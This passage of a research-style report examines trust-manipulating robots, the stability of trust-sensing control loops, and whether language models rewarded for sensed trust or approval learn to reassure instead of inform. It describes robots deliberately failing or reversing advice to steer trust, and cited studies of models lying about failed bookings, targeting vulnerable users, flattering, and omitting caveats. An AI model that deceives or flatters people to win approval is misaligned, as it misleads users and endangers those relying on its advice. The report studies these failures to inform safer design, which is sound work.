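In the cases so far, the person and the machine share a goal. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) considers robots with goals of their own. It uses "trust" more narrowly, to mean the assumption that a robot is pursuing its objective and not acting to influence anyone.

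The main example is a calculation about setting a table. A person and a robot take turns carrying plates over two rounds, up to two plates at a time. Both gain a point for every plate on the table and lose points for effort, which rises with the square of the number they carry. The robot loses 0.2 points for carrying one plate and 0.8 for carrying two. If it acted straightforwardly, it would carry two plates in each round, putting four on the table and earning 2.4 points for itself and 4 for the person.

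Instead, the robot brings one plate. A robot acting straightforwardly would do this only if carrying were much harder for it, so the trusting person concludes that it needs help and brings two plates in the second round. The robot now scores 2.8 and the person 2, and the table holds three plates instead of four. A more suspicious person who has good reason to think that carrying is easy for the robot would not be convinced by a single plate, and the robot would then do best by carrying all four.

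Misleading a person does not always leave them worse off. In a second simulation, a robot and a person pushed a table towards a target. The robot first pulled the table the wrong way, so the simulated person concluded that it cared little about reaching the target and took over. Together, they did better overall than under two strategies that did not use the person's trust in this way.

Losey and Sadigh then tried the idea on ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to balance a simulated pole. In one condition, a program always helped. In the other, it pushed the pole off balance at the start to get people more involved. People worked more in the second condition, but the pole stayed upright for less time. Their agreement that the program's goal was to keep the pole upright was 5.60 on a seven-point scale in the first condition and 3.45 in the second, though they felt they understood its goal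 about equally well in both.

The researchers conclude that the program misled people, but the extra effort may have nothing to do with trust, because an unbalanced pole needs more correction whatever people believe about the program. A random push of the same size, which participants knew to be random, would have tested this. Participants who suspected that the program had a different objective from theirs were also partly right, because its reward included getting people involved.

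People may also learn to see through such tactics with practice. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) had 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator meet an autonomous car 36 times. The car was rewarded for slowing them down, and its planner used a fixed model of how they would react. At first many yielded, but by the end they yielded less or made more progress along the road. The researchers then designed planners that account for this adaptation, and these maintained their influence better over more than 25 encounters. Experience therefore protects users less against a planner that updates its model of people than against one whose model is fixed.

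### Is this manipulation?

The four features of manipulation (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) apply differently to each case.

| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottles first | Yes | Yes | Partial | None found | 221 people |
| Staged failures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Better score, false belief | Simulation |
| Reversed advice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Better score on average, but some follow bad advice | Simulation |
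| One plate | Yes | Yes | Yes | The person loses 2 points | Calculation |
| Unbalanced pole | Yes | By the researchers | Probably | More work, pole upright for less time | 10 people |

Intent is unusually easy to establish here. Carroll and colleagues describe one test that counts an action as intended if the system took it, had alternatives, and rated none of them higher in expected reward. Applying the test requires access to the system's model of the world and its reward, which is difficult with a language model. In these planners, the model and the reward are both written out as equations. The trust-POMDP chooses staged failures because its equations predict that they will lower trust and improve the score. In the pole-balancing program, the researchers did the planning themselves and wrote the disturbance as a fixed rule.

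The next three cases are covert in a way that the first is not. When the arm moves the bottles successfully, it gives people true evidence of what it can do, even if it does not explain the order. Reversed advice and staged failures depend on concealment. Someone who knew that the arm was dropping bottles on purpose would learn nothing about its skill from the drops, and someone who knew that the advice was reversed would reverse it back. Designers can therefore usefully ask whether a tactic would still work if the machine announced it.

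By that standard, taking the bottles first is acceptable as long as skill with bottles predicts skill with glasses. It did in the experiments, because the arm never failed. If the arm were good with bottles and poor with glasses, the same sequence would resemble a swindler repaying small loans promptly before asking for a large one.

Harm is harder to judge because overall results may not show who is harmed. At a trust of 0.33, reversed advice leads two-thirds of people to the right choice, but it misleads the third who still follow the robot. If the nurse's assistant worked like this and calculated that she distrusted it, it would recommend the full antibiotic dose so that she would give the reduced one. If she did trust it that day, she would give the full dose and harm her patient.

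### Neither reward is enough

The score-maximizing planners were not rewarded for trust itself, but they still misled people. A performance reward depends on what the person finally does, not on whether honest evidence or a trick led them to do it. A planner rewarded for the right dose, or the right decision about a wine glass, can therefore use either.

Rewarding trust does not solve the problem. The simulated arm that maximized trust scored worse than the one that staged failures. Rewarding trust can also favour other kinds of deception. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025), people decided whether to let a delivery robot work alone, and the robot responded to its failures in different ways. According to a model fitted to their behaviour, long explanations repaired trust best, but denial best prevented its loss. Rewarding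 a planner for keeping trust high could therefore lead it to deny its failures.

A designer can also remove the options that would let a system manipulate trust. Carroll and colleagues suggest limiting what a system can do, or making it plan as if its outputs had no effect on certain parts of a person's state. The table-clearing research illustrates both. The arm failed on purpose only after the researchers had added that option to its list of actions. The arm that ignored trust could not have planned to manipulate it, but it did worse with real people because it reached for the glass too soon.

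Another approach is to give the machine the person's own priorities. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) use a version of the disuse model in which a person who ignores the advice makes a roughly sensible choice. They argue that a planner then gains nothing by manipulating, even without a trust bonus, if it values health and time as the person does. In their experiment, 12 students trusted a robot that learned and adopted their priorities more than two robots that did not, and agreed with it more often. The experiment did not test whether manipulation had disappeared. Manipulation did occur under Guo and colleagues' reverse psychology model, even though the person and the robot had the same goal.

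The most promising alternative is to reward accurate beliefs. *Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020) adds a reward for the overlap between what a person believes a robot can do and what it can do, calculated separately for each action. If the person thinks the arm has an 80% chance of succeeding with the glass and the true figure is 10%, the overlap is 0.1 for success plus 0.2 for failure, or 0.3. It rises to 1 when the belief is correct. The robot may still fail deliberately, but the reward favors this only when the failure shows a real weakness. Fumbling bottles that it can move safely would reduce the overlap. In experiments with 28 people and a real robot, the approach led to higher task rewards, and there was some evidence that it also increased trust.

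Even this reward depends on the accuracy of the robot's figures for its own abilities, and the planner has to estimate what the person believes. Engineers can measure how often an arm drops a glass, but for the nurse's assistant they would need to know how often its doses are wrong when the kidney test is three weeks old. If they had assumed that old tests were as reliable as new ones, the assistant would be rewarded for convincing the nurse of the same thing.

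## When does a trust-sensing loop become unstable?

A loop is unstable when its corrections drive trust further from the target or make it swing more and more widely. This can happen even if the assistant's messages are honest and the target is sensible. The conditions for instability follow from simple algebra, but the evidence from people is patchy. Some researchers have fitted models of trust to people's ratings, and others have run loops that adapted to workload or boredom. No known experiment has tested the stability of a loop that senses trust from physiological signals.

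### The simplest loop

Suppose the nurse's assistant tries to hold her trust at 60 out of 100. Once a minute it compares this target with sensed trust and adjusts its wording to close a fraction *g* of the gap:

new trust = old trust + *g* × (target − sensed trust).

The fraction *g* is called the gain. It combines how strongly the assistant responds with how strongly the nurse reacts, so the same software has a higher gain with a more impressionable user. If the sensor is exact and nothing else changes her trust, each step multiplies the distance from the target by 1 − *g*. The distance shrinks only if 1 − *g* is between −1 and 1, so the loop settles for any gain between 0 and 2. Between 1 and 2, it overshoots the target, but by less each time.

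Real sensors lag. With a delay of one step, the assistant corrects the gap as it was a minute ago. If *e*ₙ is the distance from the target at step *n*, then

*e*ₙ₊₁ = *e*ₙ − *g* *e*ₙ₋₁.

This equation has solutions in which the distance changes by the same factor λ at every step, where λ² − λ + *g* = 0. When *g* is above ¼, the two values of λ are complex numbers, and the distance swings back and forth. The product of the two values is *g*, so each has size √*g*, and the swings die out only if *g* is below 1.

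With a delay of two steps, the equation becomes λ³ − λ² + *g* = 0. At a gain of about 0.618, the left side factors into (λ + 0.618)(λ² − 1.618λ + 1). The roots of the second factor have magnitude 1, so trust keeps swinging by the same amount. Any higher gain makes the swings grow. *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0* (Matsunaga, 1999) gives the gain limit for a delay of *k* steps as 2 cos(*k*π/(2*k* + 1)), which is about 0.15 for a ten-step delay.

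The table shows trust that starts at 50, with a target of 60 and a gain of 0.8 throughout. Only the delay differs.

| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| One-step delay | 50 | 66 | 63 | 54 | 62 | 63 | 57 |
| Two-step delay | 50 | 66 | 76 | 60 | 38 | 49 | 83 |

In the last row, the assistant is still reassuring the nurse at step 3, after her trust has passed the target, because it is responding to readings from two steps earlier. Designers can easily create such a delay when they try to make a sensor more dependable. For example, waiting for three alarms in a row makes a warning more believable but delays the response by two steps.

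### A wrong sensor or a wrong target

Now suppose there is no delay but the sensor reads 15 points too low, perhaps because the nurse's pulse runs fast on a busy ward. The assistant raises her trust until the reading reaches the target of 60, when her trust is 75. The loop is stable, and the display shows no gap between reading and target. With a lower gain, her trust still reaches 75, but more slowly. Finding the error requires comparing the reading with a measure taken outside the loop, such as an occasional trust rating.

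A reversed sign is worse. If the nurse is delighted that the assistant has spotted a dangerous drug combination, her pulse may rise, and the software may classify her excitement as doubt. Reassurance then raises both her trust and her excitement, so the assistant reassures her more. Each step multiplies the distance from the target by 1 + *g*. At a gain of 0.2, a distance of 5 points grows to 31 in ten steps. Reducing the gain slows this growth but can't stop it. NASA's engineers reversed the sign on purpose to test their engagement index, but a trust sensor could reverse it by accident. The fault can be detected because the measured gap widens after each correction.

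Something similar may have happened in a study of Tetris. In *Evaluation of an Adaptive Game that Uses EEG Measures*, Ewing, Fairclough and Gilleade had ten people play versions that sped up when EEG suggested boredom and slowed down when it suggested overload. The most sensitive version kept detecting overload and calling for slower blocks, even when they were already falling at the slowest speed. The researchers suggest that the EEG pattern they had taken for overload may have meant low effort. If so, the game was slowing down for players who were already bored, which would have made them more bored, and only its lower speed limit kept it from slowing further. This loop adapted to players' mental state, not to their trust.

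The third fault is a target of "as high as possible". The gap never closes, so the assistant pushes upward at every step until the nurse's trust can't rise any further, her body stops responding, or the sensor reaches the top of its range. Setting the target to 100 in the original formula has much the same result. That loop is mathematically stable with a moderate gain, so stability doesn't show that her trust is calibrated.

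Positive feedback can also arise without a faulty sensor. *Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning* (2026) describes how it might develop between a human driver and an automated truck that follows the driver's lead. If the truck behaves unpredictably, the driver intervenes more or drives defensively. The truck's software then lowers its estimate of the driver's trustworthiness and becomes more cautious, which erodes the driver's trust further. In simulations by Guo and colleagues, a planner built on the assumption that distrustful people defy advice had a tipping point near a trust of 0.5. The planner tended to raise trust that was above that point and lower trust that was below it. Adding their trust bonus removed the tipping point in most situations.

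### Trust has a resting level of its own

People keep learning from what the assistant gets right and wrong, and this pulls their trust towards a level the assistant did not set. The simplest loop is designed as if trust stayed wherever the assistant put it.

The Beta model from the reverse-psychology simulations, in which a success adds 10 to α and a failure adds 20 to β, makes the pull easy to calculate. If α is 100 and β is 50, trust is 0.67. One success raises it to 0.69, and one failure lowers it to 0.59. As Guo and Yang (2020) show in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, the starting values matter less and less as experience accumulates. With a machine that is right a share *r* of the time, trust approaches

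10*r* / (10*r* + 20(1 − *r*)).

For a machine that is right 70% of the time, this is 7/13, or about 0.54. A controller set to hold trust at 0.70, to match the machine's reliability, has to counteract this pull for as long as people use the machine. The table gives four ways to do this, calculated from the same model. The last adds the assumption that reassurance increases α as a success does.

| What the controller changes | What it takes to hold trust at 0.70 |
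|---|---|
| The machine's record | Being right 82% of the time |
| The effect of a failure | Halving its weight, from 20 to 10 |
| What the user finds out | Hiding half of the failures |
| Reassurance | A boost worth 0.7 of a success after every task, indefinitely |

The nurse's assistant could honestly improve its record by handing its least certain cases back to her. It could also honestly reduce the weight of a failure by explaining that the error came from an old kidney test and would not affect other patients. Hiding half of the failures or reassuring her endlessly would produce exactly the same trust. In all but the first case, a monitor that compared trust with reliability would show both at 0.70 and report perfect calibration. A controller that varies only the evidence people see, like that of Akash and colleagues, therefore needs a check on whether the evidence helps people spot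 errors.

In the model, trust also becomes harder to change with experience. One failure lowers trust by 0.08 at the start, but by less than 0.01 after 100 tasks with the 70% machine. If messages affect trust in the same way, a gain that suits an experienced user will be far too high for a beginner.

These numbers are illustrative, because the weights of 10 and 20 come from a simulation and other models put the resting level elsewhere. Guo and Yang tested the Beta model on 39 people who worked with simulated drones and rated their trust after each of 100 tasks. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models, and for most people failures weighed more than successes. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), a failure counted 1.5 times as much as a success, yet total gains in trust were nearly twice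 total losses even when the robot was right only 30% of the time. With the same weights, trust in the Beta model would settle at 0.22. A controller built on one of these models would misjudge how hard to push people whose trust followed the other.

### One controller, different people

Williams and colleagues provide the best evidence that a single gain will not suit everyone. In their 2025 study, 51 people supervised simulated robots searching for survivors and reported each rise or fall in their trust. The researchers fitted equations to these reports and sorted people into three groups:

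- **Ambivalent (59.2%):** trust rose and fell at similar speeds.
- **Pessimistic (32.6%):** trust was quick to fall and slow to recover.
- **Optimistic (8.2%):** trust was quick to rise and slow to fall.

The groups also differed in how strongly their trust responded to the robots' recent performance. The optimistic group's fitted response was about 8 times the ambivalent group's when performance was poor and about 13 times when it was good. If a controller acted through performance and was comfortably stable with an ambivalent supervisor, at a gain of 0.3, its gain with an optimistic supervisor would be at least 2.4, which is unstable even without delay. These ratios are rough because the optimistic group contained only about four people.

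For the pessimistic group, the fitted response was negative, so trust tended to move in the opposite direction to performance. A controller that tried to raise these people's trust by improving performance would have the reversed-sign fault with a third of its users. The negative response may be an artefact, because the best fit for this group used the longest memory for past performance that the researchers tried, two minutes, and the measure may have missed what these people were reacting to.

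Other experiments have found different types. Guo and Yang distinguished "Bayesian decision makers", who roughly follow the Beta model, from "oscillators", whose trust fluctuates widely, and "disbelievers", whose trust stays very low. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same three types among 130 people using a threat detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time. There were 91 Bayesians, 25 disbelievers and 14 oscillators. With an oscillator, the assistant would keep correcting swings it had not caused and might amplify them. A disbeliever would receive maximum reassurance indefinitely. Yet disbelievers were the least likely to follow the detector blindly, which is sensible when it is wrong about a third of the time.

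It would help to know a user's type in advance. Chung and Yang predicted it from personality and expectations with 70% accuracy, but a program that called everyone Bayesian would also have been right 70% of the time. Another option is to fit a model to each person, as Jeevanandam and Jain did for drivers using about eight minutes of driving each. Like Williams and colleagues, they accepted only models in which trust is stable on its own, so neither study can show whether some people's trust is unstable.

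### The slower loop

Even a well-tuned loop can go wrong over weeks, because the nurse gets used to it. If firm wording appears whenever her pulse rises, it will probably lose its effect. A program that updates its estimate of how she responds would then use more of it. If a colleague takes over the device with those settings, the gain may be far too high for them.

*The role of operator state assessment in adaptive automation* (Veltman and Jansen, 2006) points out that people already adapt to their work, by trying harder or by accepting a lower standard. A computer that adapts to the person's state adds a second adaptive system, and the two may keep reacting to each other. An operator who works harder on a difficult task shows signs of strain, so the computer takes work away just as the effort is paying off. An operator who gives up looks relaxed, so the computer may assign more work. Veltman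 and Jansen argued this from a model and did not build the loop. They did record heart rate, breathing and blinks from Dutch navy operators during simulated missions, and found that changes in these signals did not follow changes in the difficulty of the task, possibly because the difficulty varied only moderately.

The model that infers trust from the sensor also becomes less accurate over time. Guo and Yang measured this effect in predictions based on the machine's record. The typical prediction error was 0.059 when people rated their trust after every second task and 0.085 when they rated it after every 25th. Williams and colleagues fitted each supervisor's model to one session and tested it on the next. For the pessimistic and optimistic groups, the worst errors were smaller with a model shared by the whole group than with personal models. The researchers attributed this to people responding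 differently in the second session, only 30 seconds after the first. A model of someone's pulse or sweating would have to stay accurate over much longer gaps and through changes in sleep, fitness and medication.

Retraining the trust model, the obvious fix, is harder when the loop is working. If the assistant keeps the nurse's trust close to 60, the new data contain few examples of strong trust or distrust for a model to learn from. Her signals will also reflect the assistant's messages, not only her opinion of its advice. Developers would need to switch off the adaptation from time to time and ask her how much she trusts the assistant.

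### What engineers can do about it

Low gain is the simplest protection against delay. A loop with a gain of 0.1 remains stable with a delay of up to 15 steps, though it takes about seven steps to halve a gap even without delay. But smaller corrections are not always safer. *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu's doctoral thesis at Purdue, compared systems that reallocated work between person and computer, either completely or in part, according to heart rate or performance. Adaptive allocation reduced errors overall, but partial changes triggered by heart rate led to about 114% more errors than the other combinations. In a second experiment, Lagu found no strong evidence that the level of automation settled within 30 minutes.

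**A dead band** is a range around the target in which the assistant does nothing. It should be wider than the sensor's usual error, which was about 13 points out of 100 in the Colorado trust experiment. The Tetris study tested something close to this by requiring EEG to change by 100%, 150% or 200% from its baseline before the speed changed. Widening the band raised the difficulty at which the loop settled, from an average of 1.9 with the narrowest band to 2.4 with the middle one and 3.8 with the widest. None of these matched the 3.3 chosen by players who controlled the speed by voice.

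**A minimum dwell time** makes the assistant wait after each change. If it waits until the effect of its last message shows up in the reading, the delay no longer matters and the limit on the gain returns to 2. Waiting has a drawback when the system divides work between itself and the user, since pilots tracked best with the shortest cycles in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation* (Scallen, Hancock and Duley, 1995). An assistant that gives advice has less reason to hurry, since people remember what it said. Graded changes might also help, but according to the review *Detecting and Improving Human Cognitive State in Real-Time Using Data-Driven Adaptive Systems*, most systems that adapt to a person's mental state switch between two levels, and only four use finer steps. The review suggests that such crude switching may disrupt people more than it helps them, citing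 a study in which participants reported more negative effects with the adaptive system.

Limits on how far the assistant may go will stop a runaway loop, but they leave the system stuck at the limit. This happened in Tetris and probably to some pilots in the Dutch flight trainer.

**Fallback to a fixed mode** deals with that case. The software stops adapting if it stays at a limit for some time, if the signal drops out, or if its corrections keep widening the gap. These checks can't detect a constant bias, because the loop's own readings still look normal. None of these studies tested an automatic fallback, but the voice-controlled Tetris game gives some idea of what people do without a sensor. Players tended to raise the speed to a level they liked early in the game and then leave it alone. They also rated this version the most immersive, though the difference was not statistically significant.

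## Would a language model rewarded for sensed trust learn to reassure instead of inform?

A language model rewarded for sensed trust would probably learn to reassure instead of inform wherever reassurance raises measured trust more reliably than evidence does. Robot planners that maximize trust use equations for how people respond, but a language model doesn't need them because training can find wording that raises measured trust through trial and error. No known study has trained a language model on sensed trust. The closest evidence comes from models trained on users' ratings and from robots trained on brain signals that register mistakes rather than trust.

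### How training on a reward works

In reinforcement learning, developers have a language model write answers. They then score each answer and adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT, with scores that take into account whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

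People can't score millions of answers by hand, so developers usually train a second program, the reward model, to predict the scores. In the most common method, people choose between two answers, A and B, and the reward model learns scores *r*(A) and *r*(B) such that the chance of someone preferring A is

e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)).

For a trust-sensing assistant, the reward model would instead predict the reading from the user's watch or EEG cap.

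Before training, a score based on sensed trust may be a fair guide to usefulness, since people often trust good answers more than bad ones. But training changes the model's answers, and the correlation may not hold for the new ones. Anything that raises the score becomes more common, including features that tend to accompany good answers without making them good, such as a calm and definite tone. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score in a way its developers did not want.

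### Two answers with the same accuracy

In this invented example, the nurse's assistant can give only the dose, which is the confident answer, or hedge by adding that the kidney test is three weeks old. The dose is the same either way and is right 80% of the time. The watch registers trust after 70% of confident answers and 65% of hedged ones, so the average rewards are 0.70 and 0.65.

A simple training rule multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(10 × reward), then rescales the two probabilities to sum to one. Each update therefore multiplies the odds of a confident answer by e^(10 × 0.05), or about 1.65. Suppose that after a confident answer, the nurse accepts 95% of correct doses and rejects 20% of wrong ones. After a hedged answer, she checks more often, so she accepts 85% of correct doses and rejects 60% of wrong ones.

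| Updates | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers | 20% | 40% | 65% | 83% | 93% | 97% |
| Readings of "trust" | 66% | 67% | 68% | 69% | 70% | 70% |
| Correct doses accepted | 87% | 89% | 91% | 93% | 94% | 95% |
| Wrong doses rejected | 52% | 44% | 34% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Right final decisions | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

After ten updates, the assistant has almost stopped mentioning the old test, although nobody told it to hide anything. A developer would see sensed trust rise slightly and overall accuracy stay level, but the nurse catches fewer than half as many wrong doses as before.

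A noisy sensor would slow this down but not prevent it. If the watch misread 29% of moments at random, a true gap of 5 points in trust would measure as about 2 points, and the same shift would take about 24 updates instead of 10. Random errors average out over many answers, but consistent errors do not, such as reading trust into a pulse that slows for a soothing voice.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out formally. With a penalty of strength β, training in this example settles at e^(0.05/β) times the original odds of a confident answer. The share of confident answers reaches 40% when β is 0.05 and 97% when β is 0.01. The penalty applies to harmful and useful changes alike, so one strong enough to keep the old test in the answer also limits what the model can learn.

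A different reward would reverse the outcome. Suppose the assistant states the probability that the dose is right, and its penalty is the square of the difference between that probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the dose is right 80% of the time, the average penalty is 0.20 for claiming 100% and 0.16 for claiming 80%. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) discusses training of this kind, and uses a reward that penalizes wrong answers and lets the model decline to answer. Such rewards require someone to know the right answer, and they also have loopholes. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) documents a small Qwen model that learned to exploit one of them.

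The example assumes that confident wording raises the sensed-trust reading. Some evidence supports this assumption for ratings. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier findings that people tend to rate confident-sounding answers higher whether or not they are correct, and builds a training reward that counts words such as "certainly" and "definitely". *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that this preference is why language models assert so much and rarely express doubt. Neither paper took physiological measurements. If hedging turned out to calm people, the same calculation would favour the hedged answer.

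### What training on approval has produced

The first detailed warning came from simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant's booking tool failed. The users could not see the failure, and they gave bad ratings when the assistant told them about it. The model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

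In another setting, users talked to the model as they might to a therapist. Only 2% of them gave good ratings to answers that encouraged a harmful habit. The model learned to identify these users from information about their character, and encouraged the habit only in them. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users regardless of the truth, often barely detected the change. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of booking.

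Llama-3-8B is a weak model by 2026 standards, and Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to be exploitable. The experiments therefore show what a model can learn to exploit when such users exist, but they don't measure how common such users are. A live bodily signal could make these users easier to find, since it would give the model direct evidence of which people reassurance calms.

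Meta then tried something similar with real users, who give a heart to about one in a thousand of its chatbot's messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which messages would get one. They added this model's score to their existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, with a weight of zero, 0.1 or 0.3, and tested each version on at least a million prompts.

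| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The model learned to say "bye" and, at the highest weight, sometimes repeated it turn after turn to people who were still talking. It also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

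The study by Han and colleagues is the best available demonstration of how a reward that only correlates with helpfulness can go wrong. They report that users' heart reactions generally went together with helpfulness, and that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. But helpfulness fell once hearts became a training target. The researchers attribute this partly to competition between goals, since pushing a model harder towards one leaves less room to improve on the others. They also found that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so it could not have done much to protect accuracy. They name trust as a signal to explore next.

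On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

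The update combined several changes, so nobody can say how much the ratings contributed. The company's account better explains why testing missed the problem. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because users had responded well. A team that tested a trust-rewarded assistant by monitoring sensed trust would also be relying on users' responses.

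### Do people trust the answers that flatter them?

Rewarding sensed trust could teach a model to reassure only if people trust reassurance more. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or did not. Those who talked to the affirming version were 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted it more and rated its answers 9% higher in quality. The version that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026 covered three experiments with 2,405 people.

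In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured both users' trust in a model and its accuracy. They gave GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, four sets of instructions and had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of the resulting personas. In a separate test, where a user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the persona told to put accuracy first ended up right 81.9% of the time. The model with no special instructions was right 59.6% of the time, and one told to agree with users 8.7%. Yet people rated their trust in the accuracy-first persona at 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the model with no special instructions.

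This doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the participants discussed opinions, not the test questions. The accurate persona may also have lost trust because of its tone, and Naveed and Fain say they cannot separate the effects of its tone and its independence. A reward for trust would push the model away from the accurate persona in either case.

More flattery does not always lead to higher ratings. In the same study, the two sycophantic personas scored no better than the model with no instructions, which already agreed with users' stated views about three-quarters of the time. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports that people rated supportive answers above critical ones, but that ratings fell when the support became excessive. A model trained on trust would therefore be more likely to learn warm, moderate agreement than gushing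 praise, which is better than the GPT-4o update's behavior but harder to notice.

People still tend to prefer a sycophantic chatbot after trying the alternatives, at least in the short run. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had brief conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

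### Rewards taken from the brain

That evidence all concerns what people say and click. A smaller group of engineers has used bodily signals as a reward, mostly for robots. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used error-related potentials, which are brief EEG responses that occur when a person sees something go wrong. A classifier estimated the probability *p* of such a response, and a simulated robot arm received 1 − *p* in addition to its rewards for finishing the task and avoiding collisions.

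Late in training, the arm completed its task in 39% of attempts with the brain signal and in none without it. With a detailed reward hand-built by the engineers, it succeeded in 54% of attempts. The classifier was right 70% to 90% of the time for most people, so a fairly inaccurate sensor can still steer training, which is consistent with the calculation for the nurse's assistant.

However, the EEG signals used to train this arm were replayed recordings of 12 people who had watched a different robot in an earlier experiment. The arm could not have learned to fool or soothe them, because its actions could not change the recordings. The result shows that a bodily signal can guide learning, but the experiment did not test what happens when the learner can affect the person producing the signal.

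Other results are mixed. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) varied the weight of the EEG term. The success rate rose from 22% without the term to 37% at a weight of 0.3 and fell to 14% at 0.5, but results varied so much between runs that the pattern is only suggestive. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used recordings of brain blood flow from 21 people. Adding the signal to the reward made no difference, but using it to adjust the robot's estimates of each action's value helped. Their classifier had learned to detect whether the robot's action was good, which may differ from what the person thought of it.

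The nearest case among generative models is an image generator. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, recorded EEG from ten people as they looked at generated pictures, and classified them as satisfied or unsatisfied with 80.68% accuracy. When someone was classified as unsatisfied, the software rewrote the prompt and tried again. With OpenAI's image model, the share of pictures that people found satisfactory rose from 65% to 92%. The paper compares the first picture with the last, so extra attempts alone might account for much of the gain, and the study had no yoked control group to rule this out. The researchers also kept the models fixed, so the models did not learn from the EEG readings.

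For text, researchers have used gaze to help predict which of two answers people prefer. *Seeing Eye to AI* (2024) gave a reward model measures of how long readers look at each word, and Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) improved on this with a more realistic model of visual attention in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) trains a language model with a reward of +1, 0 or −1 according to the emotion in a user's next message, but the user is simulated and the emotion is inferred from text. Across this work, researchers have optimized perceived error, task performance, preference and emotion, but not trust.

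### Ratings and readings compared

The most obvious difference is the amount of feedback. Because users put hearts on only one message in a thousand, Meta needed an enormous number of conversations to collect its training data. A watch could supply a reading for every message from every user, including those who never rate anything. Kim and colleagues see this as the main attraction, because pressing buttons interrupts people and takes effort. Zhang and colleagues built their system for users who cannot speak or move, for whom a brain signal may be the only feedback available.

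More frequent feedback also makes exploitation easier. A model that receives one heart reaction per thousand messages mostly learns what pleases people in general. With a sensor reading after every message, it could learn within a few shifts what calms a particular nurse.

People can choose whether to rate an answer. Someone who feels soothed by it can stop, check it and press thumbs-down, and someone annoyed by the assistant can refuse to rate it. They can't withhold their pulse without taking off the watch that measures it. Kim and colleagues describe error-related potentials as automatic and involuntary and count this as an advantage, which it is for correcting a robot arm's mistakes. When the question is whether a nurse should believe the assistant, the reward captures her first reaction but not what she concludes after thinking it over.

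Timing makes this worse, because a pulse reading taken in the minute after a dose recommendation can't reflect a laboratory result that arrives the next morning. A nurse can wait for that result before rating the dose. Most ratings are hasty too, as the GPT-4o episode suggests, but developers can ask for them later, while a first reaction has to be measured when it happens.

### When the body would be the better judge

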